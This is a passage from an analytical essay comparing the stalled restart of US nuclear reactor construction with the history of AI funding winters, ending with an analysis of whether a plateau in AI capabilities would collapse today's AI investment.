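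Safety is harder to measure. The accident made reactors look more dangerous than the public had believed, but many of the changes that followed made reactors safer.

Utilities cared most about the cost of electricity from a new plant, including the cost of building it. Nuclear power had a clear advantage over coal for plants finished in the early 1970s but had lost it in most regions ten years later. Because reactors got worse on this measure instead of levelling off, the case offers little evidence about what investors do during a capability plateau, though it does show that a technology can lose its customers when it becomes more expensive.

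### When orders fell and when spending fell

Orders fell by 90% between 1973 and 1975, but spending did not fall for years. Utilities' yearly financing of new plants of all kinds rose faster than inflation, from about $10 billion in 1970 to over $28 billion in 1982. Much of the money went to reactors ordered before 1975. The investment winter began as utilities finished these reactors, mostly in the second half of the 1980s. No company started building another American reactor until 2009, so yearly spending on new reactors must have fallen by far more than half and stayed low.

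Utilities stopped ordering reactors because they had too many plants on the way and could not easily pay for them. Construction costs had begun to rise before orders fell, but in 1974 and 1975 most utilities still believed that a reactor would give them the cheapest electricity, so worsening performance does not explain why they stopped ordering.

The oil shock, the recession that followed and high inflation can explain most of that first fall, but not why utilities kept building coal-fired plants or why orders did not return once the spare capacity had gone. By then a 1978 law had opened the market to independent power producers, whose output grew from 71 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 to almost 400 billion in 1995. A regulated utility could usually pass much of the cost of a late or abandoned reactor on to its customers, but an independent producer's investors had to bear it themselves.

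## Why nuclear construction is hard to restart, and whether AI is alike

An industry that has lost its suppliers and skilled workers may be unable to start building again at a reasonable price. The high cost of its first new plant deters other buyers, so the workers and suppliers assembled to build it disperse before anyone orders a second. American utilities faced this reinvestment problem when they began four large reactors in 2013 and finished only two.

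### Vogtle and V.C. Summer

All four reactors were AP1000s, a Westinghouse design that produces about 1,100 megawatts. The design was meant to be quick to build because factories would make large sections, called modules, that cranes would lower into place. An estimate published in 2006 put the time from the first structural concrete to commercial operation at three and a half years. Companies planned to build 14 AP1000s in the United States, but gas became cheaper and forecasts of electricity demand fell, according to POWER Magazine.

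The table compares the two American projects with the first pair of AP1000s in China. It uses figures from *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US Department of Energy. The costs are in dollars of different years.

| | Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | V.C. Summer 2 and 3, South Carolina | Sanmen 1 and 2, China |
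|---|---|---|---|
| First structural concrete | 2013 | 2013 | 2009 |
| Planned opening | 2016–2017 | 2017–2018 | 2014–2015 |
| First budget | $14 billion | $9.8 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Final cost | about $35 billion | over $9 billion when abandoned | $7.3 billion |
| Outcome | Opened July 2023 and April 2024 | Abandoned August 2017 | Opened September and November 2018 |

Even after adjusting for inflation, Vogtle cost more than twice its budget. Some of its problems could have arisen with any new design. The builders started before the drawings were complete, and by the end Vogtle's owners had asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for more than 180 changes to their licence.

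The long pause in American reactor construction also caused problems. There were too few experienced engineers and skilled workers, and companies had to open or convert factories to make the parts. Inspectors found inadequate quality control at the plant in Lake Charles, Louisiana, that made modules, and the repairs used up some of the time the modules should have saved. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) cites government findings that some components failed 40 to 80% of their tests.

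V.C. Summer's owners had a fixed-price contract that made Westinghouse responsible for overruns, but Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, which voided the contract. The owners abandoned the project rather than face a bill that might reach $24 billion. Vogtle survived because its owners, state regulators and the federal government were willing to take on more of the risk. Before the first new reactor produced power, the average household served by Georgia Power had paid about $1,000 towards its financing, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Regulators later let the company charge customers for $7.56 billion of construction costs and made shareholders bear $2.63 billion.

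The Chinese reactors help show how much of this was due to the pause. China was already expanding its nuclear industry when it started Sanmen, yet the two reactors took about nine years instead of four and a half. So a new design was enough to double the building time, though Chinese regulators also tightened their standards after the 2011 Fukushima accident. But Sanmen's cost overrun was about 54% before inflation, far smaller than Vogtle's. The pause probably accounts for part of that difference, along with China's lower wages and state-run industry.

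### Whether the second Vogtle reactor was cheaper

The best evidence that Americans could learn to build reactors again is the difference between Vogtle's Units 3 and 4. Unit 4 cost about 20% less than Unit 3, and the work was about 30% more efficient, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *5 Ways the U.S. Nuclear Energy Industry Is Evolving in 2024* (2024). The NRC's *Construction Reactor Oversight Process Resources* (2022) estimated 43,300 hours of inspections for Unit 3 and 28,500 for Unit 4, about a third fewer. The NRC had originally expected 35,000 for each.

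Spangler and colleagues looked for the same improvement in the dates on which each reactor reached its main construction milestones, but found no consistent trend. The two units shared a workforce, so a delay at Unit 3 also held up Unit 4, and the dates alone could not show how much labour each step had taken. Some of Unit 3's extra cost also went on finishing a design that both reactors used. An entirely new workforce building the next AP1000 would still save money by using the finished design, but would lack the earlier workers' experience.

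If the pair cost $35 billion and Unit 4 was 20% cheaper, Unit 3 cost about $19.4 billion and Unit 4 about $15.6 billion. Unit 4 therefore still cost roughly twice its share of the original budget. Another utility would have had to expect costs to fall much further before ordering its own reactor.

### Why nobody ordered the next one

Spangler and colleagues estimated how much more improvement was likely. In their moderate scenario, the next three American plants, each with two AP1000 reactors, would cost $10,000, $7,800 and $6,200 per kilowatt before interest and take 7, 6 and 5.5 years to build.

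Suppose a utility can justify paying $7,000 per kilowatt. A plant with two AP1000s has a capacity of about 2.2 million kilowatts, so the owner of the next plant would overpay by $6.6 billion and the owner of the one after that by $1.8 billion. The third owner would spend $1.8 billion less than it could justify. A company that built all three would still have overpaid by $6.6 billion in total, and would need to build several more plants to recover that. A company that built only the first would have paid for experience that benefits its successors, so every utility would rather let others build the first two.

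The projected savings are also optimistic. Going from the second American AP1000 plant to the fourth is one doubling of cumulative output, so a fall from $10,000 to $6,200 implies a learning rate of 38%. In France, which had a single utility and standard designs, the rate was about −14%, meaning that costs rose as more plants were built. Spangler and colleagues assume no long gap between plants, and they describe their figures as preliminary and not good enough for investors to rely on.

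China provides some support for their optimism. Its second series of these reactors, begun in 2019 or later, reached the early construction milestones in 48% less time than the first. Most were still unfinished when Spangler and colleagues compared them, and the first series had also gone well until about the fourth milestone. But one larger reactor based on the AP1000 was connected to the grid after 5.3 years. Chinese companies could afford to invest in learning because they had orders for many reactors and expected more.

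The American regulator approved six reactors that their owners then chose not to build. The NRC's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors* lists eight reactors with licences to build and operate, and only the two at Vogtle are in service. Regulation made reactors slower and more expensive to build, but these six cases weaken the claim that it stopped nuclear power, which people who want governments to slow AI sometimes cite as a precedent.

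One remedy is for buyers to share the cost of the early plants. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* estimates that suppliers need firm orders for 5 to 10 reactors of one design before they will invest. American builders have rarely had that many orders for one design, as the country's existing reactors follow more than 50 designs.

### The revival as of December 2026

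AI companies now want a lot of electricity. Data centres used 4 to 5% of American electricity in 2024, and their share could nearly triple by 2028, according to AP's *Trump Administration Announces $17.5 Billion in Loans* (2026). This demand has brought money back to nuclear power, but so far it has mostly affected existing reactors.

Palisades, an 805-megawatt reactor in Michigan, is the furthest advanced of the planned restarts. Its previous owner shut it down in May 2022, and no American reactor has ever returned to service after such a shutdown. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reports that workers had loaded the fuel and sealed the reactor by 30 November 2026. They still had to finish testing it, start the chain reaction and connect it to the grid. The new owner, Holtec, had planned to generate power a year earlier, but inspections then revealed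 cracks in about 1,400 steam generator tubes, and in September a fuel assembly tipped over during loading. Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026) reports that Holtec no longer gives a date, although it has a contract to supply power by 1 March 2027.

The restart depends heavily on public money. The federal government offered a $1.5 billion loan guarantee and gave $1.3 billion to two cooperatives that will buy the electricity, and Michigan added $300 million, according to The Nation's *Is America Headed Toward A New “Nuclear Golden Age”?*. Constellation, another power company, plans to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island and sell the power to Microsoft.

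Contracts with AI companies can sound larger than the new capacity they pay for. In January 2026 Meta announced agreements for up to 6.6 GW by 2035, according to POWER Magazine's *Meta Locks In Up to 6.6 GW of Nuclear Power*. About 2.6 GW comes from three plants that are already running, and only 0.4 GW of that is new capacity from upgrades. The other 4 GW would come from new kinds of reactor by Oklo and TerraPower, with the first units due around 2030 or soon after. In October 2026 Google agreed to buy power from Constellation to support 0.89 GW of upgrades at 11 existing reactors, according to The Vanguard USA's *Westinghouse invests $1 billion in LEU+ fuel plant*. The revival's most dependable power comes from these existing reactors, all of which utilities had ordered by the end of 1973.

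Companies and governments have announced plans for many large reactors, but nobody was building any of those below in December 2026.

| Plan | Status |
|---|---|
| Ten AP1000s at five sites, with federal loans | Loans conditional; sites not announced; construction by 2030, power in the mid-2030s |
| Six AP1000s and two South Korean reactors | $120 billion framework agreement; locations not settled |
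| Up to six AP1000s in Kentucky | Proposal by a developer, The Nuclear Company |
| Four AP1000s in the Carolinas | Duke Energy may do licensing work; no decision to build |
| V.C. Summer 2 and 3 | Partly built when abandoned in 2017; companies studying whether to finish them; no final decision |

The plans in the table may overlap, so one cannot simply add them up. The sources, in order, are AP; World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026); Patel's *The Nuclear Company Proposes 6.6-GW AP1000 Nuclear Campus in Kentucky* (2026); T&D World's *Duke Energy, North Carolina Regulators Advance Resource Plan to Meet Growth*; and BIC Magazine's *Brookfield and The Nuclear Company Partner to form new company*.

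The federal loans are meant to address the reinvestment problem. They would provide up to $17.5 billion to buy parts for ten identical reactors, which would give suppliers a reason to expand. But Westinghouse says it must still meet several conditions to get the money, and the loans do not cover construction. The timetable also limits how much builders can learn from the early reactors. If all ten are under construction by 2030, builders will start the last before they finish the first. In China, the first AP1000s ran into the same problems at about the same time, and most of the improvement came only with the next series.

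In theory, smaller reactors should ease the problem because the first one costs less. Ontario Power Generation is building the first of four 300-megawatt reactors at Darlington in Canada. In November 2026 the company said the reactor would miss its October 2030 opening date and exceed its C$7.7 billion budget, according to The Vanguard USA's *OPG* (2026). Even that budget came to about US$18,000 per kilowatt, well above Vogtle's $11,000, though it probably includes spending that benefits the other three reactors. In September the NRC permitted the Tennessee Valley Authority to build the same model.

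Very small reactors have moved much faster. Seven new American designs achieved a sustained chain reaction in 2026, two of them within about ten months of breaking ground (Freedom Bunker, *Seven Down, Three To Go*, 2026). These were physics tests and did not produce power for customers. One company, Antares, has dismantled its reactor to make room for a version it hopes to run at full power for six months in 2027. The tests show that a small team can build a reactor quickly even after a long pause, but they do not yet show that such reactors can cover their costs.

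### Nuclear power and AI compared

The reinvestment problem is severe in nuclear power because projects are large, slow and rarely repeated. The table compares these and other conditions with those in AI, though some of its figures for nuclear power and AI measure different things.

| Condition | Nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the smallest useful project | About $4 billion for a small reactor, $12 billion for a large one | A few hundred thousand dollars for a server; about $500 million in computing to train a leading model |
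| Time from start of building to income | 10 to 11 years at Vogtle; a projected 7 for the next plant | Four months to about two years for a large data centre |
| Life of the main asset | 40 to 80 years | 5 to 6 years for servers, by their owners' estimates |
| Learning | A learning rate of −14% in France | A 280-fold fall in the price of one level of performance in under two years |
| Price of what it replaces | Needs to cost about $50 per megawatt-hour to attract most buyers | No single price; subscriptions cost from $20 to $200 a month in 2025 |
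| Licensing | Ten years from the first AP1000 design application to Vogtle's licence | No general licence needed to release a model in the United States or European Union |
| Effect of one accident | Reactors finished after Three Mile Island cost 2.8 times as much | One robotaxi company closed after a crash in 2023; its main rival expanded |
| Dependence on suppliers | One designer for all ten reactors in the federal loan plan | One manufacturer for about 90% of the most advanced chips |
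| Loss of skills | 30,000 workers trained for Vogtle after about 30 years with little building | No long pause since modern AI took off in the early 2010s |

The reactor costs are median figures from the Department of Energy's modelling. Microreactors would cost less, but no company yet sells power from one in the United States. An AI firm can serve customers by running an existing model on a single server, which it can buy or rent by the hour. Competing to build the best model is much more expensive. The $500 million in the table is the estimate from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

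The largest AI data centres cost more than reactors. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, whereas Vogtle cost about $16 billion per gigawatt. AI therefore carries a risk of large sunk costs, as nuclear power does. But a data centre's owner can open one hall and earn money from it before deciding whether to fill the next, while a reactor earns nothing until it is finished.

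Data centres also open sooner than nuclear plants. In 2024 the AI developer xAI opened its first Colossus data centre after 122 days by installing the computers in an existing factory building in Memphis. That was exceptionally fast, but the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies could build data centres of a gigawatt or more in two years or less. Getting a grid connection can take longer than construction.

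### Short-lived chips and falling prices

A reactor's first licence lasts 40 years, and renewals can extend it to 80. AI servers last a small fraction of that, so AI companies must decide every few years whether to buy new ones. In 2025 Amazon cut the period over which it writes off some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI. Meta lengthened its period that year, from five years to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argued that AI chips would be worth using for only two or three years, and that companies were therefore overstating their profits. Owners reply that older chips can still do less demanding work.

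AI spending is easier to stop than nuclear spending, and also easier to restart. Most of a reactor's cost is in construction, so a utility that has finished one will normally keep running it, even if it doesn't want to build another. An AI company that loses confidence can let its equipment wear out without replacing it. If confidence returns, it can have new equipment running within a year or two.

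AI has a much better record on cost. Researchers at Stanford University found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. This is a fall over time, not a learning rate, and some sellers may have charged less than their costs, but the difference from reactors is still very large.

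Training the most capable AI model keeps getting more expensive. French reactors also became more expensive, as each new design was larger and more complex than the last. But a given level of AI performance becomes cheap as the leading developers move on to more capable models, whereas a buyer in 1990 could not get a 1975 reactor for a fraction of its original price.

Nuclear plants also have to match the price of electricity from gas, which is just as useful to most customers. Spangler and colleagues calculate that the next AP1000 plant could sell power for as little as $50 per megawatt-hour, but only with a 40% tax credit. AI competes with existing software and people's work, but it can also do things nobody paid for before, so its sellers have more freedom to set prices. They have less freedom when several companies offer similar models.

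### Accidents, licences and suppliers

One accident can change the rules for a whole industry, and Three Mile Island affected companies that had nothing to do with the plant. Reactors that were under construction at the time of the accident and finished afterwards had median overnight costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build, according to figures Pielke takes from Lovering and colleagues. The accident cannot account for all of the increase, because the number of official guides on acceptable design and construction had already grown from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978.

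The closest case in AI had a narrower effect. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, continued to expand.

A crash that injures one person is weak evidence of how governments would respond if an AI system helped to kill thousands. They might then impose something like nuclear licensing on developers. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general law requiring a licence before a developer releases a model, but governments can restrict one in other ways, such as through export controls. Copying makes AI more exposed to restriction, because millions of people may use the same model, and a dangerous flaw would reach all of them at once.

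AI also depends on a few suppliers, perhaps more heavily than nuclear power does. Nvidia designs most AI processors, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips. Chip factories are the part of the AI industry most like nuclear power. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and did not start volume production there until late 2024.

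If AI orders collapsed, however, those suppliers would still have other customers, because the most advanced factories also make chips for phones and ordinary computers. The factories that made modules for AP1000s had no comparable market.

### Entry and copying

New companies can enter AI quickly. DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, released a model in January 2025 that came close to OpenAI's best available model on several reasoning tests. Nobody could enter the market for large reactors in less than two years. If one group of AI investors gave up, another could therefore replace it sooner than in nuclear power, perhaps in another country.

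The reinvestment problem is also weaker for AI because models can be copied. Each new reactor needs its own concrete, crew and inspections, so builders have to apply what they learned all over again, and they can fail to. An AI developer has to pay for the computing each user needs, but it trains a model once and can then run identical copies for any number of users. An improvement can reach every customer on the same day.

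How quickly skills decay is harder to compare. Vogtle's builders trained more than 30,000 workers, many of whom have had no AP1000 to work on since 2024. AI researchers publish much of what they know, and the open models and software they use would still be available after a pause. Yet only a few companies have trained models at the largest scale, and they keep many of their methods secret. If those teams broke up, some of that knowledge would be lost. But their members could use their skills elsewhere in the software industry, which should help keep them in practice.

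### What would be left if funding stopped

One argument that AI is more fragile than nuclear power is that its equipment wears out faster. Pielke's figures show that American reactors produced between 769 and 809 billion kilowatt-hours in every year from 2006 to 2025, more than three decades after orders stopped. Output held up despite the winter in construction. If AI companies stopped buying chips and a fifth of their remaining stock wore out each year, only a third would be left after five years, compared with 88% of reactors if those wore out at 2.5% a year. Buildings, cooling systems and grid connections last longer than chips, but they cannot run a model without chips.

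The best reply is that a trained model, the most valuable thing AI companies make, does not wear out. It is a file, and its owner can run it on whatever chips are available in ten years' time. As long as existing uses are profitable, someone will have a reason to replace enough chips to serve them. A pause raised the cost of restarting reactor construction, but it would not necessarily do the same for AI. If computing power kept getting cheaper during the pause, as Leicht expects, the first company to return would pay less for the same training run than the last one to leave.

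That reply depends on chips continuing to improve without AI companies' money. For decades, sales of chips for computers, phones and games funded improvements, and those markets would remain. But spending on AI now funds much of the development of the fastest processors, so progress would probably slow. The cost of restarting AI development could then fall more slowly than it did before the pause, but it would have to rise a long way before the problem resembled that of building Vogtle.

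The nuclear revival would be in a worse position. Meta's contracts with existing plants last 20 years, about four times as long as a server does, and most of the planned reactors would not produce power until the 2030s. If AI companies cut their spending before then, utilities could again be building reactors for demand that does not arrive.

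## The AI winters of the 1970s and the late 1980s

Governments paid for most early AI research, so a committee or a single official could end a line of work. Machine translation lost its backers first, in the 1960s, several years before the usual date of the first AI winter.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

American military and intelligence agencies wanted to read Russian scientific papers. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated simple, carefully chosen sentences. Over the next decade the government spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. In 1964 the agencies funding this work set up a committee, ALPAC, to examine the results.

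ALPAC (1966) concluded that nobody had produced useful machine translations of general scientific text or was about to. After eight years of work, Georgetown's program still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer to produce and cost more than ordinary ones. In one test, people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

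ALPAC printed sentences from the 1954 demonstration after recent output to show how little had changed, and remarked that the old ones were more readable. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that the 1954 program handled only a restricted set of sentences, while later programs had to translate unprepared text. The researchers' own opinion is better evidence of a plateau. Victor Yngve, who led the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in 1964 that the field had met a "semantic barrier", because a program would have to understand a text to translate it well.

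Even a better program would have faced strong competition from human translators. One government translation service had 4,000 under contract and used only about 300 of them in an average month.

Funding began to fall before ALPAC reported. The Air Force, the largest sponsor, cut its yearly spending from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, then spent over $2 million in 1964 and $680,000 in 1965. Hutchins suspects that up to two thirds of the Air Force's money went on computer equipment. He also points out that several university projects, including Georgetown's, had lost their funding or closed by 1964. Two others survived into the 1970s, but substantial American funding did not return for about twenty years.

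This episode best fits the argument that plateaus cause winters of any in AI's history. Progress had slowed badly, the sponsors knew it, and they withheld funding for a long time. But the programs had stalled before they were good enough to use, so the case is a poor guide to what happens when a product that people already pay for stops improving.

### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council was the main funder of British university science, as the AI pioneer John McCarthy noted in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. By the early 1970s the council worried that AI was not delivering what researchers had promised, according to the Royal Society (2025). The two main AI groups, at Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted money for expensive American computers. The council asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician with no background in AI, for an assessment.

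Lighthill (1973) approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain, but criticized the attempt to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. The criticism was partly about capability. In programs that prove theorems, the number of possible steps grows so quickly that it cancels out the benefit of a faster computer, which is a good reason to expect a plateau. Lighthill also praised a recent program by Terry Winograd that answered typed questions about a simulated table of toy blocks, but cautioned against generalizing from one success.

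It is doubtful that the council was waiting to hear about progress. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council steered the report from an early stage. According to Communications of the ACM, the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. If so, it had largely made up its mind before Lighthill looked at any programs.

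In 1982 Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, with Michie sidelined. But a review that year recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that they were inadequate. Without British AI budgets from before and after 1973, we cannot tell whether spending fell by half.

### American military money in the 1970s

In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. Allen Newell, a leading AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon, recalled that ARPA did not ask how researchers used the money.

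This changed for political reasons. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the military from funding research without a direct military use. Congress soon repealed it, but the Department of Defense kept the rules it had adopted to comply, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). ARPA added "Defense" to its name in 1972, becoming DARPA. George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, demanded milestones and practical results, and thought that AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon".

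Roland and Shiman report that DARPA's total funding, adjusted for inflation, fell steadily from 1970 to 1976. The budget of its computing office stayed flat under Heilmeier, and basic research's share of it fell from about 60% in the early 1970s to 42% in 1980. On a flat budget, that would be a 30% cut in basic research, or more after inflation. But the difference went to applied projects, and the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that DARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much". None of these figures shows a fall of half, although AI may have fared worse than the office's total budget, which covered all kinds of computing.

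Speech recognition did lose its DARPA funding. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year programme at $3 million a year, with a second five years planned. Existing systems recognised a few hundred words if the speaker paused between them. The new target was 1,000 words of continuous speech, from a limited number of speakers in a quiet room. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came close to the target and may have exceeded it. But DARPA and the researchers had not agreed in advance how to test the systems, and some DARPA managers decided that the programme had failed. DARPA cancelled the second phase and did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984.

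DARPA's speech researchers, at least, went through an investment winter after five years of rapid improvement. IBM continued its own speech research.

### Expert systems and Lisp machines

AI's first commercial boom came from expert systems, which programmers built by interviewing specialists and turning their knowledge into rules. The best-known was XCON, which listed the parts needed for each customer's order of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers. Its designer, John McDermott, told the 1984 panel that customers with a useful tool would not give up on AI. DEC estimated that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Other companies hoped for similar savings, and Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985.

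XCON's first version had 480 rules, which staff had to keep up to date. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. McDermott was right about DEC, which could afford these staff. Most companies could not, particularly because the boom had driven up AI specialists' wages. The systems were also unreliable outside their narrow subjects and could not learn. Many vendors sold "shells", expert systems without rules, although collecting the rules was the main cost. None of the four vendors Senator considers most prominent still exists.

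The makers of Lisp machines, by contrast, lost their market to cheaper general-purpose workstations. Symbolics, Lisp Machines Inc. and Texas Instruments sold expensive workstations designed to efficiently run Lisp, the language in which researchers wrote most AI programs. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to many more customers. Their machines improved quickly, and soon they could run the same kinds of program at a far lower price. *AI Winter* dates the collapse of the Lisp machine market to 1987. As in the fibre-optic bust, firms failed because equipment was getting better, but here their competitors made the better equipment.

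The fall in spending on expert systems is hard to measure. The National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate that the North American market was worth about $250 million, with more than 12,000 stand-alone systems in use. That figure measures sales, so it can't be compared directly with the $1 billion that companies invested in 1985. Oracle and other database makers had also built rule-processing into their own products, where no survey of AI would count it. American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, partly because the patent office had changed its rules on algorithms. The title of Phillips's 1999 thesis on AI start-ups, *If It Works, It's Not AI*, describes the difficulty well, since some of the apparent fall in AI was a change of label.

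### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year programme to develop a "Fifth Generation" of computers with human-like intelligence. It eventually cost about ¥50 billion ($400 million). Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who co-founded three AI companies, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the American government spent heavily on expert systems.

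DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years. The goals included an army vehicle that could drive itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. The table gives the National Research Council's figures for federal spending on AI research. The Strategic Computing column is the difference between the council's totals with and without the programme.

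| Year | All federal AI research ($ millions) | Strategic Computing ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 106 | 49 |
| 1985 | 157 | 63 |
| 1986 | 252 | 116 |
| 1987 | 257 | 92 |
| 1988 | 274 | 115 |

Federal funding was still rising in the year after the Lisp machine market collapsed. DARPA had already abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. It then moved its computing research towards supercomputers for numerical problems such as weather modelling, partly because of general budget cuts.

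This series ends in 1988, just when later data are most needed. A narrower DARPA budget for basic research in information science, including AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, or by about 45% after inflation. But a single applied programme in intelligent systems and software received about $60 million in 1995. Federal spending on AI probably fell substantially from its peak, though these figures cannot establish that it halved. Even if it had halved from its 1988 level, it would still have been above its 1984 level in cash terms.

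The Fifth Generation project did not produce the machines its planners had described, but the Japanese government still kept it going for its full ten years.

### Whether the systems stopped improving

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to take over any human function in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". Almost any realistic rate of progress would have fallen short of that prediction. An essay in Technology's Stories treats AI's booms and busts as a history of such promises.

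Speech recognition shows that a technology can break its early promises without reaching a plateau. Progress, as measured by vocabulary size, took decades longer than early sponsors had hoped but continued through both winters. In the late 1970s an IBM program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words took about an hour to decode one sentence. In 1990 the start-up Dragon Systems demonstrated continuous recognition of 5,000 words on a personal computer, and in 1997 it sold a product that recognised 23,000 words. Dragon's founders had begun the work at Carnegie Mellon on the DARPA programme that managers judged a failure.

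Expert systems come closer to a true plateau. People had to write the rules by hand, and adding more rules did not give a system common sense or let it learn. Researchers moved on to other methods, including machine learning, so the field kept advancing after this approach had stalled. Those advances did little to help companies that sold software for building expert systems.

The limits of expert systems were publicly known well before investment fell. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported that they had "several serious weaknesses" that only fundamental breakthroughs could overcome. Federal funding for AI still rose by about three quarters over the next three years. Companies seem to have lost interest when they learned how much the systems cost to maintain, and DARPA when its contractors missed their milestones.

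### How far the winters spread

The historian's column in Communications of the ACM that disputes the first winter suggests why so many people believe in it. DARPA's new rules hurt a few famous laboratories most, and members of those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Elsewhere the field was growing. The 1977 international AI conference had nearly 1,000 registered participants, and English-language books mentioned "artificial intelligence" increasingly often throughout the decade. Neither figure measures funding, so some researchers may have been joining a field with less money to share. But together with the budgets, these figures make a general collapse in the 1970s unlikely.

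According to the same magazine, the second winter's slump lasted two decades. By 2010 books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak. But the slump was deepest in the United States and Britain, and in work labelled AI. South Korean funding for AI rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Researchers working on neural networks, the ancestors of today's systems, often described their work as "machine learning" or "pattern recognition" rather than AI.

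### Why the money was easy to withdraw

In all these episodes, research depended on a small number of funders. The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA paid for machine translation, one council dominated British research funding, and ARPA supported the leading American laboratories. When one of them withdrew support, researchers had few other places to apply. Speech recognition was set back less in the late 1970s than it might have been because IBM had its own reasons to fund it.

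Researchers also earned very little from users. Until the 1980s AI had produced hardly anything with clear commercial potential, so its budget depended on persuading sponsors that a spectacular success was close. Each missed deadline threatened the whole budget, whereas a product with paying customers can survive a disappointed sponsor. Savings can also keep a system in use, and DEC kept XCON because it saved the company money.

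The special hardware made matters worse in the 1980s. Lisp machines sold in small numbers, mainly to research laboratories, so their makers could not match the spending of firms with a mass market. Senator contrasts this with today's AI processors, which come from some of the richest companies in the world.

AI investment has fallen twice since the mid-2010s without these conditions. A 49% fall in 2015 quickly reversed. Corporate investment fell again in 2022 and 2023, when interest rates were rising, then recovered to more than $252 billion in 2024. AI systems were improving fast during both dips, and OpenAI released ChatGPT during the second.

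## What would happen to AI investment if capabilities stopped improving

As of December 2026, AI capabilities show no sign of a plateau. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon of publicly available models had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

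The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, also shows rapid progress. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models have improved by 6 points a year. *The Epoch Brief* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174 in November 2026, which was above the trend (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

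A halt in AI's progress is therefore a supposition. The argument that it would cause an investment winter needs four premises:

1. Companies' present spending depends on AI getting better.
2. Investors would recognise a plateau.
3. Sales of existing AI could not sustain the spending.
4. The funders of AI could not wait for progress to resume, or would not want to.

### Spending compared with revenue

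The table compares the capital spending of four large technology companies with the revenue of cloud businesses and AI developers. The figures come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). OpenAI's revenue figure is the company's own annualised measure, and the others are third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

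| | Yearly rate in late 2026 ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| Capital spending planned by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | 720–740 |
| Amazon's cloud revenue | 184 |
| Google's cloud revenue | 123 |
| Anthropic's revenue | 67 |
| OpenAI's revenue | 50 |

The revenue figures include ordinary cloud services, and they overlap because AI developers pay cloud companies for computing. About a third of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter was outside its cloud business. Still, the two leading developers together earn less than a sixth of what the four companies are spending.

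A year's revenue does not have to cover a year's capital spending, because the equipment lasts longer than that. Wang and Chen give a payback condition that allows for this:

yearly AI revenue ≥ *C*/*L* + running costs + *r* × *K*,
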